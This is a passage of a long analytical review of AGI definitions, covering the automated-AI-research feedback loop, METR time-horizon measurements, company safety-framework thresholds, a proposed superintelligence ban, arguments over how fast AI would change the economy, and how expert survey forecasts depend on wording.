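| −0.2 | 12 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

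When λ is larger, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and in the top row the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it is the source of the term "singularity". Genewein and colleagues expect that in any real system, limits would slow growth long before that point and produce an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows where those limits are.

When β is larger than λ, progress slows even though AI does all the research, but it may start out very fast. If automation made research ten times faster on the day it arrived, every time in the table would be a tenth as long, and even in the bottom row software would improve 1,000-fold in two years. Showing that β exceeds λ therefore rules out endless acceleration, but not a short burst large enough to matter. The equation also assumes fixed hardware, so a company could keep progress going by continuing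 to add computers.

### Computing power for experiments

The most serious objection to the loop is that researchers have to run experiments, and faster researchers don't make the computers faster. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for thinking and programming and five for waiting while a test model trains. AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the pace. In the equation, a shortage of computing for experiments lowers λ, perhaps to near zero once there are far more researchers than the computers can support.

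One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They choose more informative ones, catch mistakes before starting, and stop clearly failing runs. Better algorithms also reduce the computing time each experiment needs. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so the same machines can run over 20 times as many of these experiments. Such savings help a lot with ideas that researchers can test on small models. They help less with ideas that can be tested only on the largest models, because companies keep making those larger.

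The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure AI researchers with the cost of experiments included. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, interviewed two of the speedrun's most active contributors and had a model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work to make training 1% faster, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster.

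At the estimated cost of human progress, $10,000 should buy an improvement of about 4%. The comparison probably favors people, because the models started from a version that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, after the easy gains had been made. METR regards the human figure as very uncertain, and developers have released several stronger models since. But in mid-2026, AI was still an expensive way to make progress on this problem beyond the easy gains.

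OpenAI's staff place a higher value on AI help in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports a survey in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. Nobody should accept that trade if computing for experiments were the only thing holding research back. But the answers are guesses about a choice the researchers didn't have to make.

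Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provides evidence for both sides in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that were the most capable of their time, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. The importance of algorithms strengthens the case for the loop, since AI researchers would be improving them. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may need an enormous amount of compute to discover how to train a model, even if the final training run uses relatively little.

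### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reported that horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

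To measure a horizon, METR collects tasks, times skilled people doing them, and has a model attempt each one. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's horizon is h, the curve has the form

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)<sup>s</sup>

where p is the model's chance of success and s says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. With a horizon of 27 hours and s = 1, the model would complete 96% of one-hour tasks but only 80% of tasks that take a person about seven hours. An employer who can't check the work may care much more about the seven hours than the 27.

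The 27 hours is how long the work would take a person. The model may finish it in a fraction of that time, and the figure doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person could do in 27 hours.

The figure is also not very precise. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from under 3 hours to over 12. The task set included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on 50 tasks of 32 hours each would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR changed its task set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

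A larger problem is that the tasks are tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task, no task involves working with or against anyone else, and few have limited resources or a penalty for mistakes. A researcher who deletes the wrong data may lose a week. Witkin concludes that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

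That goes too far, because success on real research tasks has risen too, though from a much lower level. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on the shorter ones, so the length of task agents could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend would predict nearly a fourfold increase.

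But an OpenAI agent fails more than half the time at tasks a tenth as long as METR's 27 hours. The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that projections from METR's chart overstate the OpenAI figure 33-fold. Part of the gap exists because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster.

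A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. If real work followed the same trend, the gap would only delay automated research. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so the delay may be getting longer.

The agents' success also varies with the type of work. OpenAI puts it at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents struggle to plan experiments and that work which looks finished can need major corrections. Planning experiments takes the kind of judgment that distinguishes a superhuman AI researcher from a superhuman coder. METR found similar weaknesses when it asked models to design new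 tests of AI, according to Newsroom America. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

### Has research already sped up?

Time horizons measure what models can do, but the loop depends on whether models make research faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using results from unreleased models and about 15 staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and AI probably accounted for most of it. METR roughly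 estimated AI's share at 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Staff gave far higher figures in informal polls, with some saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, someone who writes code faster still has to wait for experiments to run.

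The doubling has other possible explanations. Naam notes that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The estimate is also based on an index of tasks that are easy to check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI likewise found acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

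Even if AI did double the pace, the loop might not sustain itself, because a useful new tool can raise c once without making λ larger than β. To distinguish a one-time gain from a self-sustaining loop, researchers would need to see whether progress keeps speeding up while headcount and computing stay roughly constant. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

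### How companies define the threshold

The leading AI companies include automated research as a threshold in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which abilities require stronger precautions. None of these thresholds depends on the term "AGI". The table gives the versions published in 2025.

| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI causes a "dramatic acceleration", with two years of progress at the average rate of 2018–2024 in one year |
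| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | AI helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | AI has sped up AI progress substantially compared with the past | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

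Some of these criteria concern whether AI can do a researcher's job, and others concern how fast research progresses. A company can test whether AI can do the job before relying on it, but must first decide what the job includes. An entry-level researcher who writes code all day is much easier to replace than one who also notices when a colleague's result looks wrong. The speed of progress is closer to what matters, but a company can measure an acceleration only after it has happened, and must then separate AI's contribution from that of new staff and computers. OpenAI's higher threshold can be met by either kind of evidence, which seems wise because a test of ability might give advance warning, and a measurement of speed might show an acceleration that the test failed to predict.

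The speed criteria also need a baseline, and the choice could decide whether they have been met. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled compared with 2024 and 2025, whereas the threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy is two years of progress in one at the average pace of 2018–2024. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute grew about 35-fold a year in that earlier period, so its threshold was growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in a single year. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate 10-fold growth a year, and twice that pace would be only 10 × 10, or 100-fold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, nevertheless wrote after reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

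All three companies make the final decision themselves. Anthropic's 2025 policy gives it to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, while OpenAI's leaders decide after advice from an internal safety group. Outside reviewers such as METR can disagree publicly, but they can cite only the evidence that the company lets them publish. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that a public account of what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy. His worry is reasonable, but it justifies showing the evidence to a regulator in confidence rather than leaving the final decision to the company.

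Sarma and colleagues suggest a simpler trigger: governments should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's 26% is about half that threshold, if "leading" a piece of work means the same as automating it. Companies would need to count the same way before anyone could compare their figures, and Sarma and colleagues note that each has commercial reasons not to publish first.

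### Defining superintelligence in law

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would make superintelligent AI illegal. It would also outlaw systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. This would go much further than the company frameworks, which call for stronger safeguards when a threshold is crossed. Congress has not passed the bill.

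A ban that applied only to superintelligence would take effect too late to be useful, so legislators have to name precursor traits that appear earlier. But the earlier a trait appears, the more systems have it. A law that listed the ability to improve AI software would cover many of the coding assistants on sale today, while one that listed the ability to run a research programme without people might cover nothing until a company had almost fully automated its AI research. The magazine Reason argues in a November 2026 headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

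The other common legal approach is to regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which in California is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Compute is much easier to verify than a trait, but Kaplan's figures suggest that a compute threshold could miss some of the most capable models.

In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. What the ban covered would again depend on the definition. *Research acceleration* uses the term for any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic both report that this is already happening. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses it only for fully automated AI research, which neither company has achieved. A ban in the first sense would stop engineers at these companies from using their own coding tools, while a ban in the second would permit everything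 they do now. A ban between the two would need a measure of how much of the research AI is doing, and a court would have to be able to verify that measure without relying on the company's own estimate.

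## The argument that human-level AI would change society quickly

A company that automated its AI research might soon have a far more capable system, but most people would feel little effect until somebody outside the company used it. Morris and colleagues wrote, without explaining why, that Competent AGI may bring rapid societal change. The reasons people usually give can be put together as an argument with four premises:

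1. Capability: an AI system matches skilled adults on most cognitive tasks.
2. Copying: its owner can copy it cheaply and run it fast.
3. Adoption: firms and governments start using it quickly.
4. Bottlenecks: the tasks it can't do hold back little of the gain.

If all four are true, society changes within years. Most people would agree that society had changed quickly if a fifth of workers lost their jobs, or if output doubled in ten years, which takes growth of about 7% a year. Growth wouldn't have to reach an extreme like 30% a year.

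### Matching skilled adults at work

Under the capability premise, AGI exists, so the mistakes of current systems can't refute the argument. But a system might match people on tests and still do their jobs much worse.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give examples of test results that are a poor guide to how useful AI is in practice. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. It is a much weaker test of the ability to prepare a legal filing, where good lawyers disagree about strategy and there is no answer key. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own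 tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They call it a category error to test a system in a laboratory to find out whether it outperforms people at their jobs, because the answer depends on what society lets the system do. For instance, medical researchers run experiments on patients, and they think no society should let an AI do that on a large scale.

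This confuses whether anyone would let an AI run a clinical trial, which is a question of adoption, with whether the AI could run one competently if allowed to, which is a question of capability. The two questions are separate in the argument, and testers can get some evidence about capability by giving the system long, messy projects.

Narayanan and Kapoor support tests of this kind, which they call open-world evaluations, though they want better ones. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't said how many attempts it took or checked whether the agents copied existing code. They still counted the result as further evidence that agents can work for very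 long periods without getting stuck.

### Copies and costs

Training an accountant takes years, and training a second one takes just as long. Once an AI can do accounts, adding a second AI accountant requires only the computer time to run it. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which increase with computing power.

| Advantage | What it makes possible |
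|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Today's models can already take in several books in seconds |
| Faster thinking | More computing can speed up one line of thought or run many at once |
| Larger memory | A system can keep far more material in mind than a person can |
| Independence from hardware | A system can move to a better computer, perhaps while it is running |
| Exact copying | The owner can duplicate everything a system has learned, and pause or restore copies at will |
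| Shared experience | Copies can pass on what they learn to one another |

Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company with AI researchers could increase their number by a similar factor, about 20, within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy they run today.

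The cost of running a given AI system is also falling. They estimate that it falls at least fourfold each year, which they get by multiplying a 1.5-fold improvement in hardware by a threefold improvement in software. Prices have fallen even faster, partly because AI companies were competing for customers. One study they cite found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023, and another put the average at 13-fold. If the price fell 13-fold a year, an AGI that cost $10,000 an hour would become as cheap as a $50-an-hour office worker in about two years, compared with nearly four years at the fourfold rate.

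These figures are for a fixed level of ability, but much useful work may need newer models that use far more computing. Cheaper AI could also increase demand so much that computers remained scarce. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders would both respond to lower prices by running many more copies of an AI. AI companies might reserve a large share of their computers for research. The price of computing also leaves out people's time. Google's $916.92, for example, didn't include the work of whoever wrote the prompt.

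An AI's speed helps less when its work has to wait for something outside the computer, such as a chemical reaction. A large group of identical AIs is also not necessarily much cleverer than one of them. Human organisations benefit from having different specialists, whereas today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from dividing up the work.

But identical copies are fine for an employer who needs a thousand payroll clerks, because the clerks only need to be competent individually. AI companies already serve millions of customers with copies of the same model. This premise has the best support of the four, as long as the system isn't so expensive to run that only a few copies are affordable.

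### AI as a normal technology

Competition is the best reason to expect rapid adoption. If one law firm halves its prices by using AI, its rivals have to respond or lose clients. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar argument about countries, in which those that adopt useful technologies gain wealth and military power and those that refuse lose influence, whether or not the technologies improve people's lives. AI also needs less new equipment than electricity did, and an AGI could help with its own adoption, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records.

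Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless think the economic effects will take decades. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will spread as electricity and the internet did. The phrase doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they apply it to those technologies too. They distinguish invention (a new method, such as the language model), innovation (a product that uses it), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use the product) and diffusion (the wider spread of use, often with changes in organisations, customs and laws). Each takes time, and faster invention doesn't remove the later delays, so their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down.

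Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification had little visible effect on productivity. The large gains came after factory owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines, given workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to work out these changes by trial and error.

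Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar experiments. Much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down, so an AI can't learn it by reading. Learning by practice is also slow when mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because their developers couldn't let them make as many mistakes on the road.

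The figures for early AI use also seem to support them. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images. Only 20% had used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market models came out. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, and a computer cost much more than a chatbot account, so it isn't clear that AI was spreading faster. In 2025, Narayanan gave a more striking example of low use, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using its more capable reasoning models each day.

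In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this view to the idea of a threshold. They argue that the arrival of AGI would be neither obvious nor immediately important. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and the weapon quickly affected the war. If a company declared that it had built AGI, they say, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently. The essay's subtitle states this very strongly: there is "no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

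### The critics' answers

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor said so little about AI that improves itself. They replied in AI as Normal Technology (September 2025) that such a system still couldn't remove external obstacles. Air traffic control, for example, relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. A cleverer AI might design a better system, but governments and airlines would still have to agree to install it.

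The reply works for air traffic control but is weaker for offices. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which looks for the assumptions behind slow timelines, discusses whether AGI could be developed "in an ivory tower". If an AI has to learn every trade by practising in real workplaces, employers must adopt imperfect versions before a fully capable one can exist, and everything takes longer. If it can instead acquire general skills in a laboratory and learn the rest as a new employee does, employers may suddenly have access to a very capable worker. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements". But the argument for rapid change assumes a system that learns new tasks as well as skilled people do, so they are partly doubting that AGI in this sense will arrive soon.

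Their evidence from chatbots has a related weakness. A firm that hardly used AI in 2024 may have been slow to change, or it may have correctly judged that the tools weren't reliable enough to reorganise around. Use would be low in either case, so it doesn't show how quickly the same firm would adopt something much better. Hardly anyone used reasoning models for nearly a year, for example, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to reason at length. That single change to the product removed much of the barrier that habit had created.

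History doesn't give a clear timetable either. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison for AI, but that two others deserve equal weight: the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which didn't come from radical new technologies, and the information technology boom, which ended disappointingly early. A powerful invention can therefore take decades to raise productivity, or raise it for only a few years.

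Some critics object mainly to the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens argues that change can be gradual and still be unlike anything earlier technologies caused. That may well be right, but it doesn't support the argument for rapid change.

The journalist Derek Thompson raises a more damaging problem in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which asks whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan say he agrees with them about jobs but not about danger, because AI can develop harmful abilities that even its developers didn't foresee. They accept that someone who wants to cause harm with AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. They think the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and that governments can make harm less likely by investing in defences.

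This policy is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no threshold leads to sudden effects. The argument for slow adoption is about ordinary economic use. If a new model let criminals shut down banks, life could change in a week, even if the banks took ten years to adopt the same model.

The speed of adoption will probably vary a great deal. AI companies have adopted AI for their own research within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs to it. But hospitals have to satisfy regulators and can't easily experiment on patients. The adoption premise is plausible for work that is digital, lightly regulated and easy to check, but much less plausible for the economy as a whole.

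### What the remaining tasks hold back

Suppose a clinic has 100 staff. Fifty do paperwork and read scans, and the other fifty examine and treat patients. Every patient needs the same amount of both kinds of work. An AI takes over all the paperwork and scans for free. If the first fifty staff retrain to treat patients, the clinic can treat twice as many people. It can't treat more than that, however fast the AI is, because each patient still needs a staff member's time. If the first fifty leave instead, the clinic treats as many patients as before, at a lower cost.

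The same reasoning applies to a whole economy if output needs every task in fixed proportions. Let s be the share of work that becomes free. Everyone can then do the remaining share, 1 − s, so output rises at most by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

If only a fraction m of the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, it rises by a factor of

1 + ms / (1 − s)

The last column of the table drops the assumption of fixed proportions.

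| Share of work that becomes free | Fixed proportions, all freed workers move | Fixed proportions, half of them move | Some substitution between tasks, all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.5 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 50.5 times | 10,000 times |

With fixed proportions, going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by ten, as much as all the automation up to 90%. But automating a large amount of office work might have only a modest effect. The 44 mostly digital occupations in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark account for less than a third of total American wages. If wages are a fair measure of their share of the work, making all of that work free would raise output by a factor of at most about 1.5. Spread over ten years, that would add about 4% a year to growth, while a tenfold rise would add about 26% a year.

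The formula also shows why output is an incomplete measure of social change. If AI made half of all work free and none of the freed workers found other work, output wouldn't rise, but half the workforce would be unemployed. The bottleneck premise affects whether AI makes a country much richer, but a country where the premise is false could still change very quickly, and for the worse.

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, because people can often use more of whatever has become cheap. A patient might get free advice from an AI and make fewer visits to the clinic. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one kind of task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, proportions are fixed. When σ is between 0 and 1 and all the freed workers move, the limit becomes

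[1 / (1 − s)]<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>

For σ = ½, this squares the original limit and gives the last column of the table. When σ is 1 or more, there is no limit, because doing more of the free tasks keeps raising output, however little people do of the others.

In practice AI work will be cheap but not free, which makes the differences smaller. Suppose half of all work becomes 100 times cheaper and every freed worker moves to other work. Output then grows by a factor of about 2 if σ is 0, 3.3 if σ is ½, and 10 if σ is 1. These figures leave out shortages of land, energy and materials, which would reduce the gain.

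In arguing that bottlenecks limit growth, the economists Jones and Tonetti in effect assume that substitution is difficult. O'Neill and colleagues note that people who forecast low growth also tend to assume that consumers will eventually want no more of what AI makes cheap. Substitution probably gets easier over time, because people redesign their work around whatever is plentiful, as factory owners eventually did with electricity. But this redesign takes years, so bottlenecks should limit growth most just after AGI arrives, which is the period the argument is about.

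In defense of rapid change, Genewein and colleagues offer the reply that any task that still needs people becomes more valuable, and therefore more tempting to automate. If AI did everything in drug development except run the laboratory, a company that built a good laboratory robot could become very rich. The incentive would be strong, but robots may be difficult to build, and some steps in drug development, such as waiting to see whether a patient relapses, have no obvious shortcut.

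Radiology illustrates how misleading it can be to look at only one task. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon outperform radiologists and said medical schools should stop training them. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models and has 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures, and cheaper scan-reading may lead doctors to order more scans. However, because these models do only part of a radiologist's job, the clinic's experience is good evidence of the effects of partial automation but weak evidence of what would happen if AI could do nearly all of the work.

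### What has happened to jobs

More than a billion people now use AI, but the United States had little sign of mass unemployment by the spring of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan say Thompson agrees with them about jobs because economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages had risen even in occupations that seemed vulnerable to automation.

These figures don't test the whole argument, because they describe the AI systems employers have been able to use so far, while the argument is about a system that fully meets the capability premise. They are more useful as evidence about adoption and bottlenecks. The billion users show that access can spread very quickly, but not how many hours people spend using AI or whether firms have reorganised around it, which matters more for the economy.

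If bottlenecks were important, we would expect employment in vulnerable jobs to rise. When AI does part of a job and people are still needed for the rest, the work can become cheaper and customers can ask for more of it, as may have happened in radiology. But employment could also have kept rising because most firms had hardly begun to use AI.

The unemployment rate can also miss changes in the work people do. A firm can stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now delivers parcels counts as employed, even though the economy may be getting much less from her abilities. Someone who gives up looking for work is also no longer counted as unemployed.

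Low unemployment could therefore mean that AI is not good enough yet, that firms are slow to use it, or that displaced workers are finding other jobs. Only the third explanation would be reassuring if AI became much more capable, because the first two would protect jobs only until AI improved or firms adopted it.

### One threshold or several

In this argument, the arrival of AGI is a single event after which everything speeds up. Genewein and colleagues think this picture may be wrong and suggest "a series of transformative societal changes", as AI leads to breakthroughs in one field after another. They expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks. They also think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely to stop improving before AGI, or to progress smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence, than to stall at exactly the human level. If so, some large changes would come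 before Competent AGI and others after it.

The bottleneck calculation also suggests that the biggest economic change could come well after most people would agree that AGI existed. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a system that can do half of all work only doubles output, and the much larger gains come later, as AI takes over the last few tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a single threshold, but their reason is that they expect change to be slow and uneven. They accept that capability thresholds can matter within a particular field, and they plan to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system that detects when AI agents become capable enough to transform a kind of work. They describe reaching such thresholds as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, since law and habit can still delay those effects.

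This approach is more useful to a government than waiting for someone to announce AGI. Translators needed help before any such announcement, while air traffic controllers may not need it until long after. For each kind of work, officials could track whether AI can do it, what it costs, how many employers rely on it, and where the people who used to do it have gone. Where those people go determines how much of the gain a country gets, but existing statistics are weakest on this point.

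## How forecasts depend on the definition

Forecasts made in 2026 put the arrival of AGI anywhere from 2027 to 2050. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but they also define AGI differently. One defines it as a system that passes four tests, and another as a system that outperforms leading experts at nearly all mental work. Surveys help separate these two sources of disagreement, because researchers can ask similar people about different definitions and compare the answers.

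### One capability, two dates

The clearest case is a survey from autumn 2023, which is now mainly of historical interest as a forecast. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. They put two definitions to different groups of participants, chosen at random:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
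- Full automation of labour arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

Both questions included instructions to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

In the combined forecast, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation had a 50% chance by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet its 50% date is 69 years later.

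The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor appears in more than one survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives dates of 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation in the 2022 survey. In 2016, the date for HLMI was 2061. Researchers that year expected full automation in 122 years, or 2138, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

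### What could produce the gap

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference, but they suggest several possibilities. Participants in the full-automation group had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a very hard case may well give a later date for all jobs. The HLMI group did not answer these questions first.

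The HLMI group was also the only one told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Fear of a war or an economic collapse might lead others to forecast a somewhat later date, but that fear would have to be very widespread to add 69 years.

The survey's other answers are evidence against the idea that participants thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Participants expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, well before 2047. When they named the last jobs to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work.

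It is more plausible that people answered about adoption despite the instruction. Even specialists can misread the question this way. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, but the question explicitly excluded deployment.

The method of combining answers could also have widened the gap. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each participant's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year when the average reached 50%. Suppose 10% of participants think HLMI will never be possible, and 40% think the same of full automation. The average for HLMI reaches 50% once the other participants average 0.5/0.9, or 56%. For full automation, the others have to average 0.5/0.6, or 83%, which could take decades longer. The real shares may be quite different, but the years when the averages reached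 10% fit this explanation. They depend much less on sceptics, and they are only ten years apart, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

### Other effects of the question

Forecasts also vary with the format of the question, even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their participants how likely a milestone was within a fixed number of years, such as 10 or 20, and the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first format put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the 2047 figure comes from weighting them equally.

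Forecasts also depend heavily on the share of tasks required. *Forecasting Transformative AI* reports a 2018 survey in which people at three AI conferences expected AI to be able to do 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. The same respondents gave both forecasts, so two people who agree about AI could give dates for "automation" 25 years apart if they required different shares of tasks.

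Two surveys can also define the same term differently. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013, in which 170 people working in AI gave a median date of 2040 for HLMI. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The 2016 survey, which gave a date of 2061, used a much harder definition, under which HLMI had to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The later date therefore doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly attach the older definition to the newer result when they discuss the 69-year gap.

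### Sorting the targets

Despite these slips, the RAND review is a useful guide to what people are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues list eight targets:

- doing most economically valuable work
- HLMI
- matching the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks
- matching the mental abilities of a well-educated adult
- pursuing complex goals without human direction
- automating AI research
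- automating scientific research in general, from hypothesis to experiment
- transformative AI

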